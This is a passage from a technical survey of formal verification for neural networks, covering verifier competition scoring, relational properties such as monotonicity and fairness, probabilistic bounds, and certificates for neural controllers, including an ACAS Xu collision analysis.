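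A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns. On safenlp, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, for a total of 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, so its score for the benchmark was zero. It also scored zero on soundnessbench because of eight wrong answers. If it had answered "unknown" instead of giving these wrong answers, it would have gained about 140 points and taken third place from PyRAT.

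This is a strong reason to be careful with new code, but perhaps not to avoid new kinds of property. A benchmark score never falls below zero, so failing badly on an unfamiliar benchmark is no worse for a team's score than skipping it. Agate, a new verifier, gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers because of a late bug and finished with a total score of zero.

The penalty for wrongly claiming a proof also applies only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. Its developer states that its claims that a property holds are not sound, yet it received full marks on the linearizenn benchmark because all its answers there agreed with those of other tools. On the cgan benchmark, two wrong answers reduced its score to zero.

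Such mistakes are harder to catch when a property is unfamiliar, because fewer tools look for counterexamples. On smart_turn_multimodal, one of the benchmarks that need the new format, only two tools solved anything. All 50 of their answers were counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. If the answers had been proofs, only one other tool could have refuted them. Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would remove the need to rely on competing tools to find errors.

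### A verifier built in two months

Supporting a new property takes programming work. Beyer and colleagues gave developers' time as the reason tools for ordinary software concentrate on a few kinds of property. The programming appears to be getting faster. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the second-placed verifier in 2026, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

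In the regular track, Vibecheck scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN, whose methods draw on a series of papers going back to 2018. Vibecheck received no penalties. It also solved instances from all four benchmarks that need VNN-LIB 2.0, in the first year the competition included them. The same university's older verifier, nnenum, finished eleventh with 489.3 points.

This is a single case, and the developers were unusually well prepared. Bak wrote nnenum, helps to organise the competition, and proposed or co-proposed several of its benchmarks. Most of the techniques in Vibecheck were already published, including bound propagation and the optimised linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses. Many of the problems were available from earlier years, so the developers had many tests. If the property had no benchmark and no known proof method, an agent would have had much less to work from.

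The absence of penalties is good evidence that Vibecheck is sound, but not proof. Its 1,161 counterexamples in the regular track are easy to check, but its 1,947 claims of proof rest on code that an AI system largely wrote. The competition catches a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

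## Properties that compare inputs or measure probabilities

VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a user ask about two runs or two networks in a single query, but proving the answer is often hard even for small networks. The two outputs are closely related because the inputs or weights are nearly the same, and a verifier that bounds each output separately loses that relation.

### Four comparisons as formulas

Let x and x′ be any two permitted inputs, and let label(x) be the label with the highest score. A network is monotone in input i if raising that input alone never lowers the output:

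for all x, x′: xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xₖ = x′ₖ for every k ≠ i ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Global robustness extends local robustness to every reference point at once:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ label(x) = label(x′)

Dependency fairness requires that a sensitive input, such as gender, never changes the decision:

for all x, x′: xₖ = x′ₖ for every non-sensitive input k ⇒ label(x) = label(x′)

Equivalence compares two networks on the same input, for instance an original and a compressed copy:

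for all x: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ

Cordeiro and colleagues also mention a version of equivalence that compares the networks' predicted labels instead of their scores.

These formulas are short but easy to get wrong. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define monotonicity in coordinate i without requiring the other coordinates to be equal. If two inputs agree in coordinate i and differ elsewhere, the formula applies to the pair in both orders, so the two outputs must be equal. Read literally, the formula lets the output depend only on coordinate i, which is presumably unintended. A verifier would report counterexamples for almost any useful network without showing that the formula was the cause.

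### Two copies as one network

Self-composition turns a comparison into an ordinary query about one network by running several copies side by side and treating the whole as a single larger network. Boetius and Leue build it from three parts:

1. A small generator network turns one point in a box into the inputs to compare.
2. Each of these inputs goes through its own copy of f.
3. A small checker network turns the results into one number, which is at least 0 exactly when the property holds for those inputs.

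For monotonicity, the generator takes two arbitrary values for input i and passes the smaller to the first copy of the network and the larger to the second. The checker computes f(x′) − f(x). For global robustness, the generator takes an input and a shift of at most ε in each coordinate, adds them, and clips the result to the permitted range. For dependency fairness, it makes one copy of the applicant for each value of the sensitive input, so a sensitive input with six values needs six copies of the network.

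Boetius and Leue construct the generator and the checker by hand instead of training them, computing minima and maxima with ReLU units, so the two networks represent the property exactly. The combined network's output is at least 0 on the whole box if and only if f satisfies the original property. A verifier that accepts general network structures, such as α,β-CROWN, can therefore take the query unchanged. However, an exact translation does not make the query easy to answer, and Boetius and Leue did not run any experiments.

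### What separate bounds lose

Take f(x) = 2x for inputs between 0 and 1. To prove that f is monotone, a verifier must show that f(x′) − f(x) is never negative when x ≤ x′. If it bounds f(x) and f(x′) separately, each lies in [0, 2], so it can conclude only that their difference lies in [−2, 2]. The value −2 would require x = 1 and x′ = 0, which the precondition x ≤ x′ rules out. If the verifier instead tracks d = x′ − x, which lies in [0, 1], then f(x′) − f(x) = 2d lies in [0, 2], which proves that f is monotone.

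Separate bounds lose more precision when the property compares inputs that are close together. If x and x′ differ by at most 0.01, the outputs differ by at most 0.02, but separate bounds still give [−2, 2] for the difference, because they let each input be anywhere between 0 and 1. Splitting the input range helps only when the pieces are about as small as the distance between the inputs. With five inputs, cutting each range into 100 pieces of width 0.01 gives ten billion boxes.

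Checking equivalence has the same problem. If f(x) = 2x and g(x) = 2.1x for x between 0 and 1, bounding the two functions separately only shows that g(x) − f(x) is between −2 and 2.1. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.1x, which is at most 0.1.

Differential verification applies this idea to whole networks. Layer by layer, the verifier computes bounds on the units in each copy and on the difference between each unit and its counterpart in the other copy. In a linear layer that both copies share, the constants cancel and the weights multiply the differences. At a ReLU unit, the verifier uses the fact that if the input in one copy is larger by some amount, the output in that copy is larger by between zero and that amount.

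A slightly larger example is

f(x) = 3x − ReLU(2x − 1)

again with inputs between 0 and 1. This function rises with slope 3 up to x = 0.5 and with slope 1 after that, so it is monotone. When x increases by d, the first term increases by 3d. The input of the ReLU unit increases by 2d, so its output increases by at most 2d. The total change is therefore between d and 3d, and never negative.

Other methods fail on this example unless they split it into cases. Interval arithmetic on separate copies gives a difference between −4 and 4. Linear bounds on the combined network are tighter, but they can give a lower bound of at most −0.5 because they treat the two ReLU units as unrelated. The differential method also needs to keep formulas in d. If it kept only numbers, the first term would rise by 0 to 3 and the second by 0 to 2, which gives a lower bound of −2.

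### Why global robustness needs an exception

The formula for global robustness given above is useless for almost any classifier, because only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy it. Suppose a network gives one input the label A and another the label B, and every point on the straight line between them is a permitted input. If the property held, moving along the line in steps no longer than ε would never change the label, so the second input would have the label A, not B. Local robustness avoids this problem because it covers only chosen reference points, which usually lie some way from a boundary between labels.

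Boetius and Leue describe two fixes from earlier work. One limits how much each score may change between nearby inputs, without requiring those inputs to get the same label. The other adds a label meaning "not robust here", which the network can output near the boundaries between labels.

A third repair uses the network's own confidence. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require

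for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ ⇒ label(x) = label(x′)

The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The confidence conf(x) is the largest of these numbers. Labels may now change near a boundary, provided the network's confidence there is at most κ.

For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two labels, and a score difference of 10(x − 0.5). Its label changes at x = 0.5, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 only when x is more than 0.11 from 0.5. The property with κ = 0.75 therefore holds for ε = 0.1 and fails for ε = 0.12.

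The result depends on the scale of the scores as well as the labels. If the score difference is 100(x − 0.5), every label stays the same, but the network is confident just 0.011 from the boundary, so the property fails for ε = 0.1. If the difference is only x − 0.5, the confidence never exceeds 0.62, so the precondition never applies and the property holds for every ε without constraining the network. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that making confidence match accuracy is a separate research field.

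### Proofs for networks of up to 50 units

Athavale and colleagues built their method on Marabou, using two copies of the network. Marabou works with piecewise linear functions, so they had to approximate softmax. With two labels, softmax is a smooth S-shaped curve in the difference between the scores, which they replaced with 35 straight segments accurate to within 0.005.

With more labels the approximation is cruder, because they replace a sum of exponentials by its largest term. For n labels this can change the confidence by up to

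(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

in addition to the small error from the segments. That is 0.17 for three labels, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, they run the verifier at κ minus this error, and their soundness theorem also assumes an approximate confidence above 0.5. With ten labels, as in digit recognition, κ would have to be at least 1, so the method cannot certify anything. They give its range as two to five labels.

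They trained networks of up to 50 units on four public datasets: German Credit (good or bad credit risk), Adult (income above $50,000), Law School (passing the bar exam) and COMPAS (reoffending). For German Credit, the verifier proved global robustness at thresholds above 0.75 and found violations below 0.7. Searching for the lowest provable threshold took 45 seconds. For the other three networks, the verifier proved global robustness at thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

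Athavale and colleagues conclude that the German Credit network is robust for all input distances at a confidence of at least 0.75. If this is literally true, the property holds only because no input has a confidence above 0.75. If some input had label A with confidence above 0.75, every other input would also need label A, but the violations at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels. The tests covered distances only up to 1.0, so the proof could still cover such inputs if some inputs differ by more than that.

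There is a similar doubt about the Adult and Law School results. With two labels, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so a threshold just above 0.5 excludes only inputs close to a boundary. The property is then nearly the same as the original, which a network can satisfy only by giving every input the same label. High accuracy doesn't remove the doubt, because a network that always gives the more common label can score well on an unbalanced dataset.

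The fairness results are more varied:

| Dataset | Sensitive input | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proof | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proof | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 seconds |
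| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proof | 171 minutes |

The German Credit proofs are strong because a threshold of 0.5 includes nearly every applicant, even borderline ones. For COMPAS, the method found counterexamples for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity, the counterexample at 0.99 depends on the approximation. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on it, the confidence was 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, but the method cannot determine whether it is fair in between. The last proof took almost three hours for a network of at most 50 units.

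Differential verification has since improved on this. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes TwoSafe, a verifier for confidence-based robustness that extends an earlier differential tool, VeryDiff. A zonotope is a set described by linear functions of shared variables, so it can preserve the relation between two copies, as the formulas in d did. The developers compared TwoSafe with the method of Athavale and colleagues, with two hours per problem. In some cases TwoSafe proved the property while the older method reported a counterexample. The developers checked all of these counterexamples by hand, and none was real.

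### Comparisons in the 2026 competition

Two of the benchmarks that need VNN-LIB 2.0, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu, appear to test monotonicity and the comparison of two networks. Each has 50 instances with about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues list these results:

| Tool | Monotonic: proofs | Monotonic: counterexamples | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: counterexamples |
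|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 50 | 34 | 4 |
| CORA | 0 | 47 | 28 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 | none listed | none listed |

All 50 monotonicity properties are false, presumably because nobody trained these networks to be monotone. The benchmark therefore tests whether a tool can read a query about two runs of a network and find a pair of inputs that violates the property. It provides no evidence that tools can prove monotonicity.

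The isomorphic_acasxu results are better evidence, because most of the answers are proofs and α,β-CROWN settled every instance, but every tool timed out on the equivalence query that Alberti and colleagues tried. The competition's queries may cover smaller regions or allow larger differences. Without a description of the benchmark, we can't tell how demanding the 46 proven properties are.

Results on older benchmarks show that tools can prove monotonicity in some settings. Both collins_rul_cnn and nn4sys include monotonicity properties, though those in collins_rul_cnn are only local. Seven tools settled all 62 instances of collins_rul_cnn, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances of nn4sys.

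### From single violations to rates

Dependency fairness has a weakness that better verifiers cannot fix. As Boetius and Leue point out, a network satisfies it trivially if it never receives the sensitive input. Such a network can still reject far more women than men if other inputs, such as occupation, are related to gender. To detect this, a property has to compare the two groups' acceptance rates. One common requirement is

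P(accept | group A) / P(accept | group B) ≥ 0.8

Rates are also useful for safety, as in the earlier requirement that a network give a wrong answer on at most one input in a thousand. Both requirements need a distribution over the inputs. Computing such a probability exactly is #P-hard, for the reason given earlier, but proven upper and lower bounds on it are often enough.

Branch and bound can produce that range. Boetius, Leue and Sutter developed a method of this kind, which works as follows:

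1. Bound the network's output over a box of inputs.
2. If the bounds show that every input in the box violates the condition, add the box's probability to the lower bound on the violation probability.
3. If the bounds show that no input in the box violates it, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. If neither is certain, split the box and repeat.
5. Stop as soon as the lower and upper bounds settle the question.

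The earlier two-unit network, which computes the distance between x₁ and x₂, shows how this works. Suppose both inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an output above 0.5 counts as a violation. At first the violation probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

The method first cuts the square into quarters. In the two quarters where both inputs are in the same half of their range, linear bounds show that the output is at most 0.5. These quarters contain no violations, so the upper bound on the violation probability falls to 0.5. In the other two, the output can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the method cuts each into quarters again. Of the eight smaller squares, two contain only violations (apart from a corner with zero probability), two contain none, and four are undecided. Each has a probability of 1/16, so the violation probability is now known to be between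 0.125 and 0.375.

| Round of splitting | Undecided squares | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.21875 | 0.28125 |

The true probability of a violation is 0.25. The method proves that this probability is at most 0.4 after two rounds, and at most 0.3 after four. A limit of exactly 0.25 is also true, but the method would never prove it, because the upper bound always stays slightly above 0.25. Ordinary branch and bound for ReLU networks does not have this problem.

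To bound a fairness ratio, a verifier computes a separate range for each group's acceptance rate. Suppose the rate is between 0.42 and 0.46 for group A and between 0.48 and 0.54 for group B. The ratio is then between 0.42/0.54 = 0.78 and 0.46/0.48 = 0.96, so it could be above or below the required 0.8. If more splitting narrows the ranges to 0.44–0.45 and 0.50–0.51, the ratio is at least 0.44/0.51 = 0.86, which proves that the requirement holds.

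Boetius, Leue and Sutter use bound propagation from ordinary verifiers in the first step. They report that this reduced solving times on several existing benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

The number of inputs remains a serious limit. The undecided boxes lie along the boundary between violating and safe inputs. Halving their sides doubled their number in the example, but it would multiply their number by about 16 with five inputs and by about 2^783 with the 784 pixels of a small digit image. Choosing carefully which input to split helps, but proven ranges are practical mainly for networks with few inputs or for small regions.

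### Sampling instead of proving

A much simpler method is to draw inputs from the distribution, run the network and count the violations. About 38,000 samples are enough to estimate a violation probability to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. This number does not depend on the network's size or its number of inputs, which is why sampling is also common for language models.

The guarantee is weaker than a proof in two ways. First, an unlucky sample can make it wrong, in this case up to once in a thousand uses. A range from branch and bound cannot be wrong in this way, although rounding errors can still affect it. Second, rare events require many samples. If 6,900 samples contain no violations, a developer can claim with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is below one in a thousand, but a claim of one in a billion would require about 6.9 billion samples without a violation. Sampling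 also can never show that the probability is exactly zero, whereas branch and bound can if it proves that every box is free of violations.

### Who checks the distribution?

The results of both methods hold only for the input distribution that someone chose. In the example, both inputs were uniform and independent. If each input is still uniform but the second always equals the first, the network's output is always 0, and the violation probability falls from 0.25 to 0. If instead x₂ = 1 − x₁, it rises to 0.5. An engineer could measure each input accurately but separately, find that each matches its assumed distribution, and still have a proven range of 0.22 to 0.28 that excludes the real system's violation probability.

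Real inputs are rarely independent. An applicant's income, age and occupation are related, and so are the speed and distance of an approaching aircraft. Assuming independence is still tempting because it makes the second and third steps of the method easy, since the probability of a box is then the product of the probabilities of its intervals. For images, nobody has a formula for the distribution. A researcher can substitute a generative network, but the resulting theorem applies only to the images that network produces.

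Sampling has an advantage here because it needs only example inputs, not a formula for their distribution. A developer can draw the examples from records of past use, which preserves the relations between inputs. The guarantee then covers future inputs only if they resemble past ones. If a lender advertises to a new group of customers, its distribution of applicants changes, and a fairness ratio that was above 0.8 may fall below it.

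The proof can account for part of this uncertainty. If the true distribution gives every event a probability within 0.05 of the assumed one, an upper bound of 0.28 becomes 0.33, which may still be good enough. This correction is too large for rare events, since a proven bound of one in a million would become roughly one in twenty. For them, it works better to assume that no input is more than ten times as likely as under the assumed distribution, which raises the bound only to one in 100,000. But the verifier cannot justify the 0.05 or the factor of ten, so someone has to do that separately.

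A property that covers every input in a region also relies on the assumption that real inputs stay in the region. This assumption is much weaker because it doesn't specify how often each input occurs. The property also remains meaningful when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who finds a violation with a probability of one in a billion can use it every time, so a small violation probability offers little protection against attacks.

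## Properties of a controller running over time

Fairness checks and error rates concern a network that runs once for each input. When a network controls a system in a closed loop, engineers want to know which states the whole system can reach. They cannot determine this from a bound on a single output.

### Following a set of states

The most common method is bounded reachability. The verifier begins with the set of possible starting states and repeats three operations at every step:

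1. Bound the controller's outputs over the current set of states.
2. Push the states and outputs through the system's dynamics, which gives a set containing every possible next state.
3. Check that the new set contains no unsafe states, then use it as the current set.

If the check succeeds k times, the system is safe for k steps. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the verifier instead checks whether the whole set lies inside the goal region at some step.

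Every round after the first starts from a set that may already be too large, so errors build up. In the heated room from the introduction, the next temperature is 0.9x + 1 + 0.5 · ReLU(22 − x), where the last term is the controller's heating. Suppose the room starts between 15 and 22 degrees, and the verifier bounds the heating separately from the rest.

| Step | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
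| 0 | 15 to 22 | 15 to 22 |
| 1 | 18 to 20.8 | 14.5 to 24.3 |
| 2 | 19.2 to 20.3 | 14.1 to 26.6 |
| 3 | 19.7 to 20.1 | 13.6 to 28.9 |

By the second step, the computed range includes temperatures above 25 degrees, so the verifier cannot prove that the room never gets that hot, even though the real room is settling at 20 degrees. The upper bound after one step is too high because it adds the heating that only a 15-degree room would receive to the temperature of a 22-degree room.

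Linear formulas in x remove this error because they combine the heating and the heat loss into the earlier formula 0.4x + 12, which gives the true range.

A second kind of error arises between steps, when the verifier replaces a complicated set of possible states with a simpler shape. Suppose a system has two state variables, and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin. If both variables start between −1 and 1, the possible starting states form a square. After one step the square is tilted, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide. Boxing the set at every step multiplies the width by the same factor each time. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

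Cutting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces both errors, but it takes much more computation when there are many variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables gives 4,096 pieces. This growth is a major reason why the closed-loop competition's specifications cover at most 40 seconds.

Akinwande and colleagues divide existing tools into two families. Propagative tools carry a set forward step by step, as in the examples above, though usually with shapes more flexible than boxes. They lose too much precision. Combinatorial tools translate the network and the dynamics into one large optimisation problem with yes/no variables. This preserves the relations between the two but does not scale to large networks.

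Their own tool, CLIPPER, is designed to combine the advantages of both. It chains all the steps into one graph and carries linear bounds through it, so the bounds on a late state can still be functions of the starting state. In the rotating example, these bounds would give the exact square after eight steps.

Nonlinear dynamics require extra work, because a term such as the sine of a pendulum's angle is neither linear nor a standard activation function. CLIPPER encloses the term between two surfaces made of flat pieces, then replaces each surface with a single linear bound. If the result is too loose, the tool can split the problem by fixing a controller unit as on or off, or by cutting the range of a state variable at some step. Cutting the range tightens the linear bounds on every nonlinear term that depends on that variable.

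Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but the verification problem still grows with the number of steps. All of these methods prove only time-bounded claims, which are safety properties even when the claim is that a system reaches its goal.

### Collisions in a much-verified system

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows how much a closed-loop analysis can add. Researchers had spent years verifying properties of its 45 networks, but Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most of that work did not address the system's main purpose, which is to avoid collisions.

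In avionics, engineers normally turn a system's safety requirements into a complete specification for each component. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, argue that this is usually impossible for a network, because its expected behaviour is defined only by a set of examples. They propose verifying the whole system instead. In their model of ACAS Xu, the controller runs once a second while the aircraft move continuously. The intruder comes into view 8,000 feet away, and the verifier has to show that the two aircraft stay at least 500 feet apart for the next 20 seconds.

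Bak and Tran analysed a much larger range of encounters. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's operating range. Both fly at constant speeds, the system's own aircraft at between 100 and 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. Bak and Tran define a collision as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

Their other assumptions favour the system:

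- The intruder flies in a straight line.
- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows each piece of advice immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one.

Even at the highest closing speed, an encounter lasts at least 25 control steps, and slow ones take far longer. Following every possible encounter forwards would be expensive, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

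1. Divide the collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each possible turn, compute the states that lead into it one second earlier. The motion is linear while the turn rate stays fixed, so this computation is exact.
3. Run the networks to find which of those earlier states actually produce that turn.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, the original cell is unreachable. If a state lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, there is a path from a valid start to a collision.

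The third operation would normally require neural network verification. Bak and Tran avoided verifying the network by rounding the state to a grid before each run. Each region then contains only finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This works for a network of any size or design if it has few input variables.

Rounding changes the system, so a collision in the rounded version might not occur in the original. When Bak and Tran found such a collision, they made the grid finer, repeating this until they found encounters in which the original networks also led to collisions. They proved that this process eventually either shows that a rounded system is safe or finds an unsafe run of the original.

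The collisions are strong evidence against the networks because they occurred under such favourable assumptions. A real system must also cope with noisy sensors, slow pilots and intruders that turn. The result applies to networks compressed from an early prototype, as the paper's title makes clear, not to every version of ACAS Xu.

With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system avoids collisions. This is weaker evidence of safety because the proof relies on the same favourable assumptions and checks for a collision only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,400 feet per second, an intruder can fly straight through the 1,000-foot collision zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that a standard technique could extend the analysis by enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks.

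None of this contradicts the earlier proofs. Property 3, for example, only rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and approaching head-on. It does not specify which way to turn, and it does not cover the advice one second later.

Obeying property 3 cannot prevent a collision if the aircraft are at the same altitude, because they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 30 feet sideways in that time. With the largest angles that the precondition allows, they still pass within about 200 feet of each other whatever the network advises. The property is a reasonable check that the network responds to an emergency, but the aircraft must turn much earlier to stay apart.

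### Certificates for unlimited time

Bounded reachability covers only a limited number of steps, so most proofs for unlimited time use a certificate instead. No method can find a proof in every case, because the general problem is undecidable. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) mentions a similar construction for controllers that are decision trees with simple threshold tests, so the difficulty is not limited to neural networks.

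A barrier function B proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 at the next state.

The states where B is at most 0 then form an invariant that contains every starting state and no unsafe one.

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step, and its controller is a network that halves the speed at every step:

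d(t+1) = d(t) − v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) − 0.5 · ReLU(v(t))

The unsafe states are those with d < 0. As explained earlier, the invariant must leave the car enough distance to brake. A car with speed v needs v + v/2 + v/4 + …, or 2v metres, to stop, so a natural barrier function is

B(d, v) = 2v − d

If the car starts at least 10 metres from the wall with a speed between 0 and 4, B is at most 8 − 10 = −2. If the car is past the wall, d is negative and B is positive. At the next step, B becomes 2 · 0.5v − (d − v), which equals 2v − d, so B keeps the same value and never rises above 0. The car therefore never hits the wall, however long it runs.

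To check the third condition automatically, a user builds one merged network that takes d and v as inputs, runs the controller, computes the next state, and outputs the value of B at both the current and the next state. The verifier then searches for an input where B is at most 0 at the current state and above 0 at the next. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds. B is often a trained network itself, and the merged network then contains two copies of B, one copy of the controller, and the dynamics.

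A *Lyapunov function* V proves a different claim, that the system settles at a target state. It must satisfy these conditions in a region where V is below some limit c:

- V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V is lower at the next state than at the current one, except at the target.

Since V keeps falling, a run that starts in the region never leaves it. If V and the dynamics are continuous and the region is bounded, the run also approaches the target. The absolute value |x| is a Lyapunov function for the earlier system, which halves its state at every step. In the merged query for that system, the verifier looks for a nonzero state whose next state has an equal or higher V.

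Close to the target, V changes very little, so even slightly loose bounds cause false alarms. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small region around the target. The proof then shows that every run eventually enters this region, which is a true liveness property because it sets no deadline. This proof works like the ones that use the ranking functions described earlier. A barrier function proves only safety, though for unlimited time.

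Both kinds of certificate appear in the 2026 verification competition:

| | cersyve | lsnc_relu |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 12 | 80 |
| State variables | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| Parameters in each network | about 1,000 to 4,000 | 275 |
| What the verifier checks | The certificate respects the constraints, and its region is an invariant | V falls within a ring of states |
| Kind of claim | Safety for unlimited time | Part of a stability proof |

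Ladner and colleagues report that the cersyve proposers built two certificates for each of nine common control tasks, one from initial training and the other from further fine-tuning. The competition uses 12 of the resulting networks.

The lsnc_relu benchmark concerns a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The controller and the Lyapunov function V were trained together. Each instance covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. If V falls everywhere in a ring, a run in that ring must eventually move inwards. But random rings may leave gaps, so proving all 80 instances may not prove stability for the whole region.

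The proposers also replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. This removes the sines and cosines, so more tools can be used on the problem. A proof then holds for the imitation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

A system with six state variables is still small. The closed-loop competition includes systems with twelve, but only for time-bounded claims. Even for these claims, Akinwande and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the best tools could not yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited expressivity of properties among current challenges.

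### Systems with random disturbances

Wind and sensor noise can cause a few very unlikely runs to violate a requirement. Suppose a positive state x halves at each step with probability 0.9 and doubles with probability 0.1. It starts at 1 or below, should eventually fall to 0.1 or below (liveness), and must never reach 10 (safety). A run could double its state at every step, so neither requirement holds for all runs. A more useful requirement is that the system reaches the target safely with high probability.

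A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. A reach-avoid supermartingale uses one to prove both requirements at once. For a probability of at least p, it is a function V that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is lower than the current one by at least a fixed amount.

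The third condition prevents runs from continuing forever without reaching either the target or an unsafe state. It also limits the risk of reaching an unsafe state, because a quantity that starts at 1 or below, is never negative and does not rise on average has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10.

In the example, V(x) = x satisfies all three conditions for p = 0.9. Its expected next value is 0.9 · 0.5x + 0.1 · 2x = 0.65x, which is at least 0.035 below its current value outside the target. V is also at least 10 in the unsafe region. The system therefore reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 90%.

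Using V(x) = x³ instead raises the guarantee to 99.9%. The expected next value is 0.9125x³, which is still a decrease, and V is at least 1,000 in the unsafe region. The true probability of failure from x = 1 is only about one in 6,600, so even this bound could be tighter.

For a network V, the verifier has to bound the average of V over possible next states. With two outcomes, the merged network needs one copy of V for each, plus one for the current state. If the noise varies continuously, the verifier can divide its range into small intervals, bound V from above on each, and weight the bounds by their probabilities. More noise variables require more intervals. The assumed distribution of the noise must also be justified separately.

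A reach-avoid supermartingale has no deadline, so it proves true liveness with a stated probability. Omega-regular supermartingales extend this approach to requirements about infinite runs. A requirement is omega-regular if a finite-state automaton, such as a Büchi automaton, can recognise the infinite runs that satisfy it.

The simplest example requires the system to keep returning to some region. V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount outside the region, and it may rise by a limited amount inside. V is finite after every visit, so it cannot keep falling forever without another visit. The system therefore returns infinitely often with probability 1. For more complicated requirements, V also depends on the automaton's state, which records the parts of the requirement the run has already met. These requirements are also true liveness properties, but verifying them requires a V that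 works for every combination of system state and automaton state.

Such a requirement can also be used to train a controller. Kazemi and colleagues translate *absolute liveness* requirements, which remain true of a run no matter what finite beginning is added to it, into rewards for reinforcement learning. Their method provably converges to an optimal policy even when the learner does not know how the environment works. But the theory covers only environments with finitely many states, and it does not prove anything about an already trained neural controller.

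### Requirements in temporal logic

Writing a separate kind of certificate for every requirement is laborious. Temporal logics instead let engineers combine simple conditions with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Signal temporal logic* attaches time intervals to these operators. For example, an engineer can require that "at every moment in the next hour, the room will be between 19 and 21 degrees at some point in the following five minutes".

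The logic also gives each run a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. (Researchers call this margin "robustness", but it is unrelated to local robustness.) Suppose the heated room has to be between 19 and 21 degrees at some point in the first two steps. If it starts at 15 degrees, its temperatures are 15, 18 and 19.2. The margin at each step is the distance to the nearer limit, counted as negative outside the range, so the three margins are −4, −1 and 0.2. For an "eventually" requirement like this one, the run's margin is the largest of these, 0.2, so the run satisfies it. For an "always" requirement, the run's margin would be the smallest, −4, so the run would violate it.

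ReLU units can compute minima and maxima exactly, so a user can chain the controller and the dynamics for the required number of steps, add units that compute the margin, and use an ordinary verifier to check whether the output is always positive. In the example, the smallest margin for any starting temperature between 15 and 22 degrees is 0.2, which proves that the controller meets the requirement.

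This makes a complicated requirement simple to state as a query, but answering the query takes no less computation. The requirement is also a safety property as long as every interval is finite. A check at separate time steps can miss a violation between them, as in the ACAS Xu analysis.

*Linear temporal logic* also allows operators without a time limit. Hosseini and colleagues describe their framework as the first for the full logic that handles several neural agents with memory. Its basic conditions are linear inequalities on the environment's state, and the environment may behave unpredictably, for example because of wind. The verifier has to track each agent's memory as part of the state, even though the requirements do not mention it.

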